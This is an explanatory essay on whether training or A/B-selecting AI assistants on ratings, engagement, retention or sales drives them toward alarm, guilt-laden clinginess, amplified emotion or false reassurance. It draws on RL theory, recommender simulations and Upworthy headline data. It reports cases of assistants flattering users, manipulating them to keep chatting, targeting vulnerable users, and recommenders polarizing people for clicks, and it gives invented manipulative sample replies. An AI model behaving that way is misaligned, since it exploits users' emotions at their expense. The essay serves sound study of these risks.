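# Whether optimizing AI assistants for engagement or conversion drives them toward emotional escalation

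## What counts as emotional escalation, and which signals are assistants optimized for?

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can see whether users press a thumbs-up button, write another message, come back the next day or pay for a subscription. Developers can use this data to train the next version of the assistant or to choose between candidate versions.

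Advertisers and online media have optimized for engagement and conversion for years, and critics have complained for about as long that what holds an audience often doesn't serve it. The concern with assistants is that if frightening, clingy or inflammatory answers bring in more visits or sales than sober ones, an assistant that developers tune on visits or sales may drift towards such answers, even if nobody at the company wanted that. This is hard to test, partly because "engagement" and "emotional" each cover several things.

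### From raw text to a released assistant

An assistant starts as a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It learns grammar, facts and the registers people write in, from calm to hysterical. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training.

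OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. The company first fine-tunes the model to imitate good answers written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a rating, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The reward signal is the number this process is meant to raise. OpenAI combines several reward signals for, among other things, correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

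People cannot rate every training response by hand. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings or behaviour, and use its score as the reward signal. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an unusually plain case at Meta, with a model that writes advertisements rather than an assistant. They took pairs of past ads that differed only in wording, marked the wording with more clicks per view as the better one, and trained a reward model to score the better wording higher. They then trained the ad writer to maximize the average, over prompts *x* and texts *y*, of

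$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \alpha\,\text{length}(y).$$

The first term, *r*, is the reward model's score. The second measures how far the current model, π, has moved from the model it started as, π<sub>ref</sub>. The third counts the length of the text, and the weights β and α set the size of the penalties for drift and length. Length has its own penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. There is no separate penalty for tone, so if a breathless style happened to raise *r*, only the general penalty on drift would limit it.

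Training typically produces more than one candidate version of a model. To choose between them, a company can run an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. OpenAI tries promising candidates on a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. An A/B test doesn't change the model itself, but a company that repeatedly releases the version with the better numbers exerts selection pressure, meaning that traits become more common because they go with higher reward.

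### Ratings, engagement, retention, conversion

A user rating is a thumbs up or down, or a vote for one of two answers. Developers can use ratings at almost any stage after pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a signal similar to the thumbs-up, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and used its score as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. They also recommend using the score to check new versions before release, and they counted actual hearts in the A/B test that followed.

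Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, messages sent or time spent. Click-through rate, the measure in the Facebook study, is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown. None of these measures shows why somebody stayed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that manipulative messages from companion chatbots increased engagement, and that anger or curiosity explained the increase better than enjoyment did.

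Developers can also train on engagement directly. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a method that searches through possible continuations of a conversation and trains models to prefer replies that led to more engaged users. It defines engagement as the user's reaction relative to the purpose of the conversation, which was either emotional support or persuasion for a good cause. This is very different from time spent in an app, so results about one may not apply to the other.

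Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between the eighth and fourteenth day after first using Meta AI. They caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. This makes sense, because a visit next week is difficult to trace to any single answer today. Retention is easier to use when choosing between finished versions of a model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports such a case from April 2025. In A/B tests of several versions of GPT-4o, users preferred one version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version but withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

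Retention can also influence training indirectly, when developers choose a rating for the model to learn from because it predicts return visits. Han and colleagues chose hearts over other ratings partly because hearts predicted retention best. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher.

Conversion means that a user takes the commercial step the operator wants, such as buying or subscribing. The operator is whoever runs the product, which may be a shop or clinic that has built its assistant on another company's model. Most advertising ultimately aims for conversions, but Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are so rare that the conversion rate is much noisier than the click rate. Rarity matters less to an operator with many customers and two versions of an assistant to compare.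 It can test different wordings of the assistant's standing instructions and keep whichever sells more, without training anything.

### Three forms of escalation and an opposite error

From here on, "emotional escalation" means that an assistant raises the emotional intensity of an exchange above what the facts and the user's interests warrant. Intensity alone does not count. An assistant should tell someone who describes crushing chest pain "go to an emergency room now", or something blunter, and a soothing reply would fail them.

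Developers that have drawn this line put it in roughly the same place. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, permits appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant" and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence and leaves people free to weigh it, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning.

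Escalation need not be deliberate, whereas manipulation is deliberate as Akbulut and colleagues define it. A model that writes alarming sentences only because such sentences scored well has escalated, whatever one thinks about its intentions. Escalation also does not have to succeed to count, and finding out whether it works takes a separate kind of study. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

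Most people think of emotional escalation as alarm and urgency, where the assistant overstates a danger or the need to act at once.

An assistant applies attachment pressure when it uses guilt, neediness or fear of missing out to keep a user from leaving. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in assistants, lists related tactics, including cliffhangers that hold back information, reproaches such as "I thought you forgot about me", and affectionate sign-offs after a purely factual question. The list also includes a cheerful "It's so great to see you!", which need not pressure the user. The benchmark's grader judges these behaviours against what the user asked for.

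In amplification, the assistant affirms and strengthens an emotion the user already has. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o version it withdrew includes "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions". Amplification overlaps with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. But an assistant can be sycophantic without amplifying emotion, for example when it praises a weak essay and the user stays calm.

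Any account of escalation also needs to include unwarranted reassurance, in which the assistant lowers concern that the facts justify. Otherwise, a developer could stop an assistant from alarming users by making it reassure everyone, and a test that counted only alarm would record a complete success.

People sometimes disagree about what the facts warrant. Doctors broadly agree on medical warning signs, but there are no agreed signs for a quarrel with a sister, so judgments of escalation there will depend a good deal on who is judging.

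### One headache, five answers

Suppose a user writes that they have had a dull, mild headache two or three afternoons a week for about a month. It fades by evening and they have no other symptoms, but they are starting to worry. The answers below are invented, and the statements about signals are guesses.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant might write | Signal it might plausibly raise |
|---|---|---|
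| Proportionate | "Headaches like this are common and usually harmless. Missed meals, too little water and poor sleep are frequent causes, so note when they come. See a doctor if they get worse or are still coming in a few weeks. Get emergency help if one is sudden and severe, or comes with fever and a stiff neck, confusion, weakness or trouble speaking." | User rating; retention, if the advice turns out well |
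| Alarm and urgency | "A headache that keeps coming back can be the first sign of a brain tumour. Don't wait. Book a scan today." | Conversion, if the operator sells scans; engagement, if the user stays to ask about tumours |
| Attachment pressure | "Leaving already? I'll be worrying about you all evening. Promise you'll come back tonight and tell me how your head is." | Retention; messages sent |
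| Amplification | "You're right to be frightened. A whole month of this, and nobody is taking it seriously! Anyone would be at the end of their rope." | User rating, if the user feels understood; messages sent |
| Unwarranted reassurance | "It's nothing. Everybody gets headaches. Put it out of your mind." | User rating, because it is pleasant to read |

The alarming answer opens with the true statement that recurring headaches can be a sign of a tumour. It misleads by leaving out that this is rare and then demanding that the user act. A check for false statements would miss much of this distortion, which seems to be why Anthropic counts technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression.

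The reassuring answer is nearly right for this user, but it omits the circumstances in which it would be wrong. If the headache had arrived within seconds and were the worst of the user's life, "Go to an emergency room now" would be the proportionate answer, and friendly advice to keep a headache diary would be dangerous.

The last column could easily be wrong. People may give an alarming answer a thumbs-down, or find a needy one creepy and cancel their subscription. The same answer can also raise one signal and lower another, for instance by bringing the user back tonight but driving them away next month.

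An assistant may also over-warn for reasons that have nothing to do with engagement. In its document, Anthropic criticizes overly cautious advice "driven by fear of liability", and a company afraid of lawsuits might well prefer an assistant that tells every user with a headache to see a doctor. An assistant's alarming advice is therefore not by itself evidence that optimizing for clicks or sales caused it. Showing that requires comparing assistants optimized with and without those signals.

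### Pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated

Psychologists commonly describe emotions by valence, which runs from negative to positive, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. Terror and gloom are both negative, but terror is higher in arousal. Elation and contentment are both positive, but elation is higher in arousal.

Escalation is mainly a matter of arousal, but many studies measure only valence. A common tool is the sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text into positive and negative, and it would group the tumour warning with a subdued note of condolence. When Han and colleagues trained a model on hearts, such a classifier rated the replies as more positive, and the team noticed more cheerfulness and more exclamation marks when reading them. The exclamation marks hint that arousal also rose, but the classifier did not measure it.

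Whether language is positive or negative doesn't settle whether it is emotionally escalated. Readers who click more on negative headlines may be responding to sad news told calmly. If an assistant becomes more positive, that is evidence against its having become more alarming, but it may still have become more excitable, or warm in a way that makes people feel guilty about leaving.

### The chain of premises

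The claim that optimization drives assistants towards escalation depends on three premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Developers or operators optimize the assistant on the signal, in training or by choosing between versions.
2. The signal goes with escalation, so that an escalated answer tends to score higher than a proportionate answer to the same question.
3. Nothing else in training or review cancels the effect.

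The first premise depends partly on what companies do in private. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks but does watch whether users return. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it restates its intention to optimize responses for user benefit, not revenue. These stated intentions don't fully settle the question, because a company can keep engagement out of its reward signals and still optimize for it through A/B tests.

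The second premise contains several claims, one for each pairing of a signal with a form of escalation, and there is no reason to expect them to be all true or all false. For example, optimizing for ratings might increase amplification and reduce alarm, while optimizing for conversion might do the reverse. Two papers that both use the word "engagement" may be studying different pairings, so evidence from one does not necessarily support the claim in the other.

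On the third, developers do build in counterweights. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted hearts. Counterweights can fail, however. OpenAI believes that its April 2025 changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Counterweights can also be built for harms other than emotional escalation. Meta's safety reward model learned from adversarial prompts and harmful replies to them, so a needlessly frightening answer to an innocent question about a headache would probably pass.

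## How could a reward signal favour an emotional tone that nobody asked for?

Reinforcement learning acts on whole answers. When it makes a well-rated answer about headaches more likely, it also makes that answer's length, opening and tone more likely. A tone that no developer asked for can therefore spread if it tends to accompany whatever earns reward. A short derivation makes "tends to accompany" exact and shows what to measure to find out whether an alarming tone spreads.

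### Training as reweighting

Take the objective that Jiang and colleagues used for their ad writer and drop the penalty on length. For a prompt *x*, training then looks for the policy π, meaning the model's probabilities over possible answers *y*, that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the measure of drift described earlier, and β sets its price. The policy that does best is

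$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write out the KL divergence between any policy π and this π*. Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy scores higher than π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the original model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the result as the updated belief.

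Training multiplies the probability of each of the original model's possible answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. This can make a rare answer common, but an answer with probability zero stays at zero. A smaller β penalizes drift from the original model less, so 1/β measures the strength of the optimization.

Now let *g* be 1 for an alarmed answer and 0 for a calm one, so that the average of *g* is the frequency of alarm. Differentiating that average with respect to 1/β gives

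$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g,r).$$

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for any bounded trait, though its β is 1/β here. Alarm becomes more frequent while alarmed answers score higher on average than calm ones, and less frequent while they score lower. The result closely resembles the Price equation in biology, in which the covariance between a trait and the number of offspring drives the trait's change from one generation to the next.

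We can't infer whether an assistant will become more or less alarming just from knowing that its company optimizes for engagement. To find out, someone has to collect alarmed and calm answers to the same prompts and compare their reward scores.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions on which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several new replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This made the model less sycophantic on prompts where correcting replies had scored higher, but on prompts where agreeing replies had, sycophancy rose with the number of replies to choose from.

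Real training only approximates the formula, because the proof assumes exact optimization. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. The formula is therefore probably better at predicting whether a trait will increase or decrease than by how much.

### What a small advantage does

If every alarmed answer scores exactly Δ more than every calm one, training multiplies the odds of alarm by *e*<sup>Δ/β</sup>. A starting frequency *p* becomes

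$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

Suppose 5% of the original model's answers are alarmed.

| Δ/β | Alarmed answers after training |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 51% |

The outcome depends on the advantage relative to β, so a developer can alter it without changing the reward signal. With Δ/β at 1.5, alarm would reach 19%, and halving β would raise that to 51%.

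Real alarmed answers vary in score, so alarm can become more common even if it lowers the score on average. If nine in ten alarmed answers are clumsy and score 1 point less than a calm answer, while the tenth is gripping and scores 4 points more, alarm loses half a point on average. Under weak optimization (1/β = 0.2), its frequency falls from 5% to 4.8%. But at 1/β = 1 its frequency is 23%, and nearly all of the alarmed answers are gripping. The covariance in the derivation is calculated under the current policy, so it turns positive as optimization removes the clumsy alarmed answers. Shapira and colleagues warn more generally that a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change. A pilot run with weak optimization could therefore falsely reassure a developer.

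### When users differ

The example so far treats all users alike. Suppose instead that for 2% of users alarm has an advantage of Δ/β = 3, perhaps because they are anxious and keep asking for more, and that for everyone else Δ/β = −1. If the model can tell the two groups apart, alarm rises from 5% to 51% in the small group and falls to 1.9% in the large one. The overall rate is

$$0.02\times 51\% + 0.98\times 1.9\% \approx 2.9\%.$$

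The overall rate of alarmed answers falls by almost half, which may well look like success to anyone who watches only that rate. But anxious users, who make up one user in fifty, now receive ten times as many alarmed answers as before, and more than a third of the total.

If the model could not tell users apart, it would have to use one policy for everyone, and the average advantage of −0.92 would reduce alarm to about 2.1%. The harm in the example depends on the model's ability to tell users apart. It might do this from their wording, the course of the conversation or stored memories of earlier conversations, all of which also make an assistant feel personal.

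Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed a model targeting vulnerable users in an experiment where 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. They also explain why ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk. Users reveal things about themselves as they talk, so a model can learn what works on particular kinds of user. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general.

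### From one reply to a whole conversation

A reward can also cover several turns. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for entire sequences of steps, with the total reward in the exponent. The optimizer can choose only the assistant's replies, although the result, taken literally, would let it choose the user's too. Each assistant reply still gets credit for the reward it makes likely later on.

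A reward based on ratings of single answers favours an alarming tone only if people rate alarming answers highly. But a reward that counts messages over an evening can favour alarm even if people hate it, as long as fear keeps them typing. The system can then get more reward by changing the user's mood.

Developers can already reward a single reply for the mood changes that follow it, and they do so for good reasons. *EIBench* (2026) trains a model by rewarding each reply according to how it changes a simulated user's emotional state. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards an emotional-support model for bringing the user closer to a target state, either immediately or over the following turns. Both methods reward explicitly chosen emotional changes. A reward that counts messages has no emotional target, so training would favour whichever mood produced the most messages.

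Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the user scores the system's actions. In their main example, a system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure +100. A system maximizing the total score would therefore leave Bob alone over one step but convert him over three or more.

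They also prove a more general version for a user with two possible states, where the system can push the user irreversibly from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the push than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead should push.

Making a reward look only one step ahead does not always help. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a one-step reward favours it and a longer one may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. In their analysis, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow kinds time to work, but it also takes delayed harms into account, and which effect is larger depends on the case.

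In practice, training became unstable when Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten turns, and they found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### The incentive to change the user

Most of the earlier theory is about recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a feed. A recommender can get more clicks by finding what its users like or by ending up with users who are easier to please.

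In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to what happens when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news site that publishes inflammatory stories may make its readers more interested in such stories, or drive moderate readers away. In either case, its predictions of what readers will click could improve without the site serving its original readers any better.

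Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation that makes the incentive easy to see. A recommender suggests 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. One of the five simulated users starts out clicking left-wing articles 40% of the time and the others 10% of the time. Whenever the recommender shows users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles.

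The trained recommender first inferred a left-wing user's political leaning. It then showed that user mostly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but made the user more polarized, and it collected more clicks afterwards. It used much the same strategy on all the partisan users but not on the centrist.

Their definition of user tampering is useful beyond news feeds. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it acts differently from how it would have acted after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. For an assistant, the analogous test would be to compare it with one trained the same way on users who could not be frightened.

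Long-term rewards also left users worse off in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). A recommender optimized for long-term engagement achieved an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for one optimized only for the next click. But judged by users' initial preferences, the content chosen under the long-term recommender scored −0.08, against 1.99 under the short-term one. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less.

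These simulations show that a learning algorithm can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but they cannot show that one does, because the researchers built it in. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves, drawing on studies of social media, and call it greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences more predictable, and say that they chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded. In the toy news service of Krueger and colleagues, showing a user an article always increases interest in its topic. The simulations also model opinions and tastes, not fear or loneliness. Moods might be easier to change than political views, but they also fade sooner, so a system would have less time to gain reward from changing them.

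### Selection without training

Nothing in the covariance result requires anyone to update a model. If software draws *N* answers from an unchanged model and shows the user the one with the highest score, Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of a trait changes by exactly

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right),$$

where *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. If alarmed answers make up 5% and always outscore calm ones, picking the best of 4 yields alarm 19% of the time, and picking the best of 16 yields it 56% of the time.

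Companies also select among whole versions of an assistant. This can restore incentives that training had excluded, as one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggests. In it, a simple program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gained half a point in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its current-round score, and it learned to defect, as intended. They then trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this selection added, cooperation often prevailed, although each copy still learned only from the current round.

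A company that keeps whichever version wins its A/B test does something similar by hand. It might reward only single replies in training, so the model isn't trained on whether users return the following week, and then choose between versions by how many users came back. That choice can favour attachment pressure even though the training didn't reward it.

The versions need not differ in training either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, lists both training techniques and system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives, as ways to steer the model away from flattery. An operator can also use a system prompt to steer a model toward a more emotional tone, and may not notice doing so. For example, an operator might add "stress the cost of delay" to the prompt and keep it because bookings rise.

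How well this works depends on the number of users and the size of the change. Suppose, for illustration, that calm answers lead to a purchase 10% of the time and alarmed ones 12% of the time. If one version gives alarmed answers 4% of the time and another 6%, their sales rates are 10.08% and 10.12%. By the usual rule of thumb, a test would need about nine million users per version to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A dental clinic will never have that many, but ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's post, could run the test on less than 4% of them. If a new instruction raised the share of alarmed answers from 5% to 50%, a test could detect the effect with about 19,000 users per version. Small operators are therefore unlikely to drift gradually towards alarm through their tests, but they could easily adopt it through a single large change.

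Selection of this kind can also override people's judgment. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the GPT-4o update slightly "off" before OpenAI launched it. The company went ahead because the A/B results were favourable, and later withdrew the update.

### Goodhart's law

Engagement appeals to developers partly because it often goes with value in ordinary use. People ask follow-up questions when an answer was worth following up. But that link can fail once somebody optimizes for follow-up questions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a pattern in the data usually breaks down when people start relying on it to control something. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating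 the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two of them apply well to tone. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates only partly with the goal, so selecting for follow-up questions also selects for anything else that provokes them, such as worry. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A slightly urgent answer may well go with a serious question that deserves a longer conversation, but that may no longer be true when the urgency is extreme.

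How badly optimizing a measure turns out depends on the answers for which the measure differs most from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

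A KL penalty does not guarantee protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, which is reassuring for training on predicted ratings. Rewards based on raw behaviour could have much heavier tails, for example if a few terrified users each sent hundreds of messages in a night.

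### When alarm does not spread

The mechanism needs variation in tone. With a constant advantage Δ, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, which is zero if the original model never writes an alarmed answer to a given prompt and tiny if it almost never does. If one answer in ten thousand is alarmed at the start, even Δ/β = 3 raises the frequency only to 0.2%, and a short training run might never include an alarmed answer to reward. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, which optimization can hardly amplify where the original model sticks to what it knows regardless of what the user believes. But editing the system prompt can immediately bring variation back.

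Alarm also fails to spread if it erodes trust and the reward reflects that loss. Suppose an alarming answer brings two extra messages tonight but drives away one user in twenty, each of whom would have sent fifty more messages over the next month. Alarm is ahead by 2 messages per user if the reward counts only tonight, but behind by 0.5 if it counts the whole month, so the covariance changes sign. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reproduces OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

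Measuring engagement over a longer period is not enough if the company averages only over active users. Messages per active user can rise as frightened users leave, because the average no longer includes them. The news site that alienates its moderate readers has the same problem.

Finally, other parts of the reward can outweigh the advantage. Suppose alarm gains 2 points on a signal from user ratings and loses 1 point on a signal for accuracy and proportion. If the developer weights the ratings at 0.2 and the other signal at 0.8, alarm loses 0.4 points overall. With β = 0.2, its frequency falls from 5% to 0.7%. If the developer changes only the weights, to 0.4 and 0.6, alarm gains 0.2 points overall and its frequency rises from 5% to 12.5%.

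## Do headline tests show that alarm wins clicks?

Under the covariance result, alarm spreads if alarmed answers score higher than calm answers to the same prompt. News websites have made a similar comparison many thousands of times, because they often try several headlines for one story and score each by its click-through rate. The best-known collection of these tests comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 and known for clickbait. Most analyses of the tests measure negative wording, which is a much broader category than alarm.

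### How Upworthy tested its headlines

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the records of 32,487 experiments that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Upworthy commonly asked its editors to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising few. When somebody opened a page on the site, the software picked one version at random, showed it as a preview with an image, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the totals on a dashboard, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and chose a version to publish across the site, sometimes against the test results.

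On an ordinary news site, a frightening headline may get more clicks because the event itself was frightening or because the headline ran on a busy day. Each Upworthy test showed different previews of the same story to the same pool of visitors, so any difference in clicks too large for chance must come from the preview. Some tests also varied the image, but researchers can limit the comparison to headlines shown with the same image.

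The tests assigned headlines to readers at random, but editors chose the words, so a headline containing "awful" may also be blunter or more specific than its rivals. To estimate the effect of a negative word, researchers have to pool thousands of tests and adjust for other features, such as length. They can't adjust for everything, so the evidence is weaker for the effect of a kind of word than for the effect of a particular headline.

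Matias (2024) reports that randomization may have failed in 22% of the archive's tests. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a web cache probably showed every visitor the same version for a while, then switched to the next. Teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

### A small advantage for negative words

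The most cited analysis is *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). The researchers set their hypotheses and methods before they received the main data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Of 22,743 trials, they kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines. A program counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

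These percentages are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%. One more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline is shown. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, Upworthy would have needed more than two million views per headline to detect such a difference in a single test, but the headlines in the sample averaged about 3,800. An editor looking at one test at a time could hardly have noticed the effect, because it is visible only across many tests combined. A reward model also learns from thousands of comparisons combined, so it could pick up a preference that no editor had spotted.

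*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. The headlines in each pair advertised the same story, with the same image, in the same week. Negative-emotion words were more common in the winners. The estimates imply that a headline with such a word beats an otherwise similar one without it about 54 or 55 times in 100. Words like "I" and "she" helped slightly more. Predictions using all the linguistic features together were right only 54.4% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss, so these features explain little of why one headline beats another.

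Even an advantage this weak can matter if selection repeats. An optimizer could start with a large pool of headlines, 5% of them negative, and in each round draw random pairs and refill the pool with copies of the winners. If a negative headline beats a non-negative one 54.5% of the time, negative headlines would make up half the pool after about 34 rounds. This assumes that the advantage stays the same as negative headlines become common, which is doubtful.

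Upworthy's current editors have replied to the negativity finding by pointing out that the effects are small, the data are old, and a headline containing a negative word isn't necessarily negative. One of their examples is a headline about Jimmy Carter proving "the haters wrong", which is complimentary even though a word count would classify two of its words as negative.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) tested this objection in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*. They reproduced the original results, then used two large language models to score how negative or positive the meaning of each headline was. With these scores, negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive headlines no longer attracted fewer. Gligorić and colleagues had also found no significant effect of positive words. The advantage of negativity on Upworthy therefore looks real, while the penalty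 for positivity may be a by-product of counting words.

Both methods also fail to distinguish negativity from escalation, because nobody compared the headlines with the facts. The more negative of two headlines about a famine could easily be the more accurate, in which case the cheerful one would be closer to unwarranted reassurance.

### Sadness gained clicks and fear lost them

A negative headline can be sad, frightening or angry, so Robertson and colleagues analysed some emotions separately, using a second dictionary that links words to particular emotions. They had predicted that sadness, fear and anger would all increase clicks, but only sadness did.

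| One standard deviation more of this in a headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative words | +1.5% |
| Positive words | −0.8% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Moral words | About −2.4% |
| Length | About +4% |

Words expressing fear, the emotion closest to alarm and urgency, reduced clicks. This runs against the expectation that optimizing for clicks produces frightening text. The result for anger was inconclusive, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. Moral words also reduced clicks, and they weakened the advantage of negative words when both appeared in a headline.

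However, Robertson and colleagues also examined 24 blends of two emotions and found more clicks on headlines that scored high on outrage or disapproval. They had not registered a prediction about these blends, so the finding is a lead for further research and weaker evidence than the result for fear.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger did so much worse than expected because earlier research had mostly measured sharing, which is public. People choose what to share partly to manage their reputation and show which group they belong to. Clicks are private, and people click on far more than they share. Fear and anger may matter more for what people pass on than for what they read, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* at least reports in its title that negativity helps with sharing. Conversations with an assistant are also mostly private, so if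 this explanation is right, click results are a better guide to them than sharing results.

*The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) used the same archive to test a wide range of cues that earlier research and industry advice had identified as important. The cues affected clicks overall, but the earlier work was not always a useful guide to whether a given cue would help or hurt, which is another reason not to rely on intuition here.

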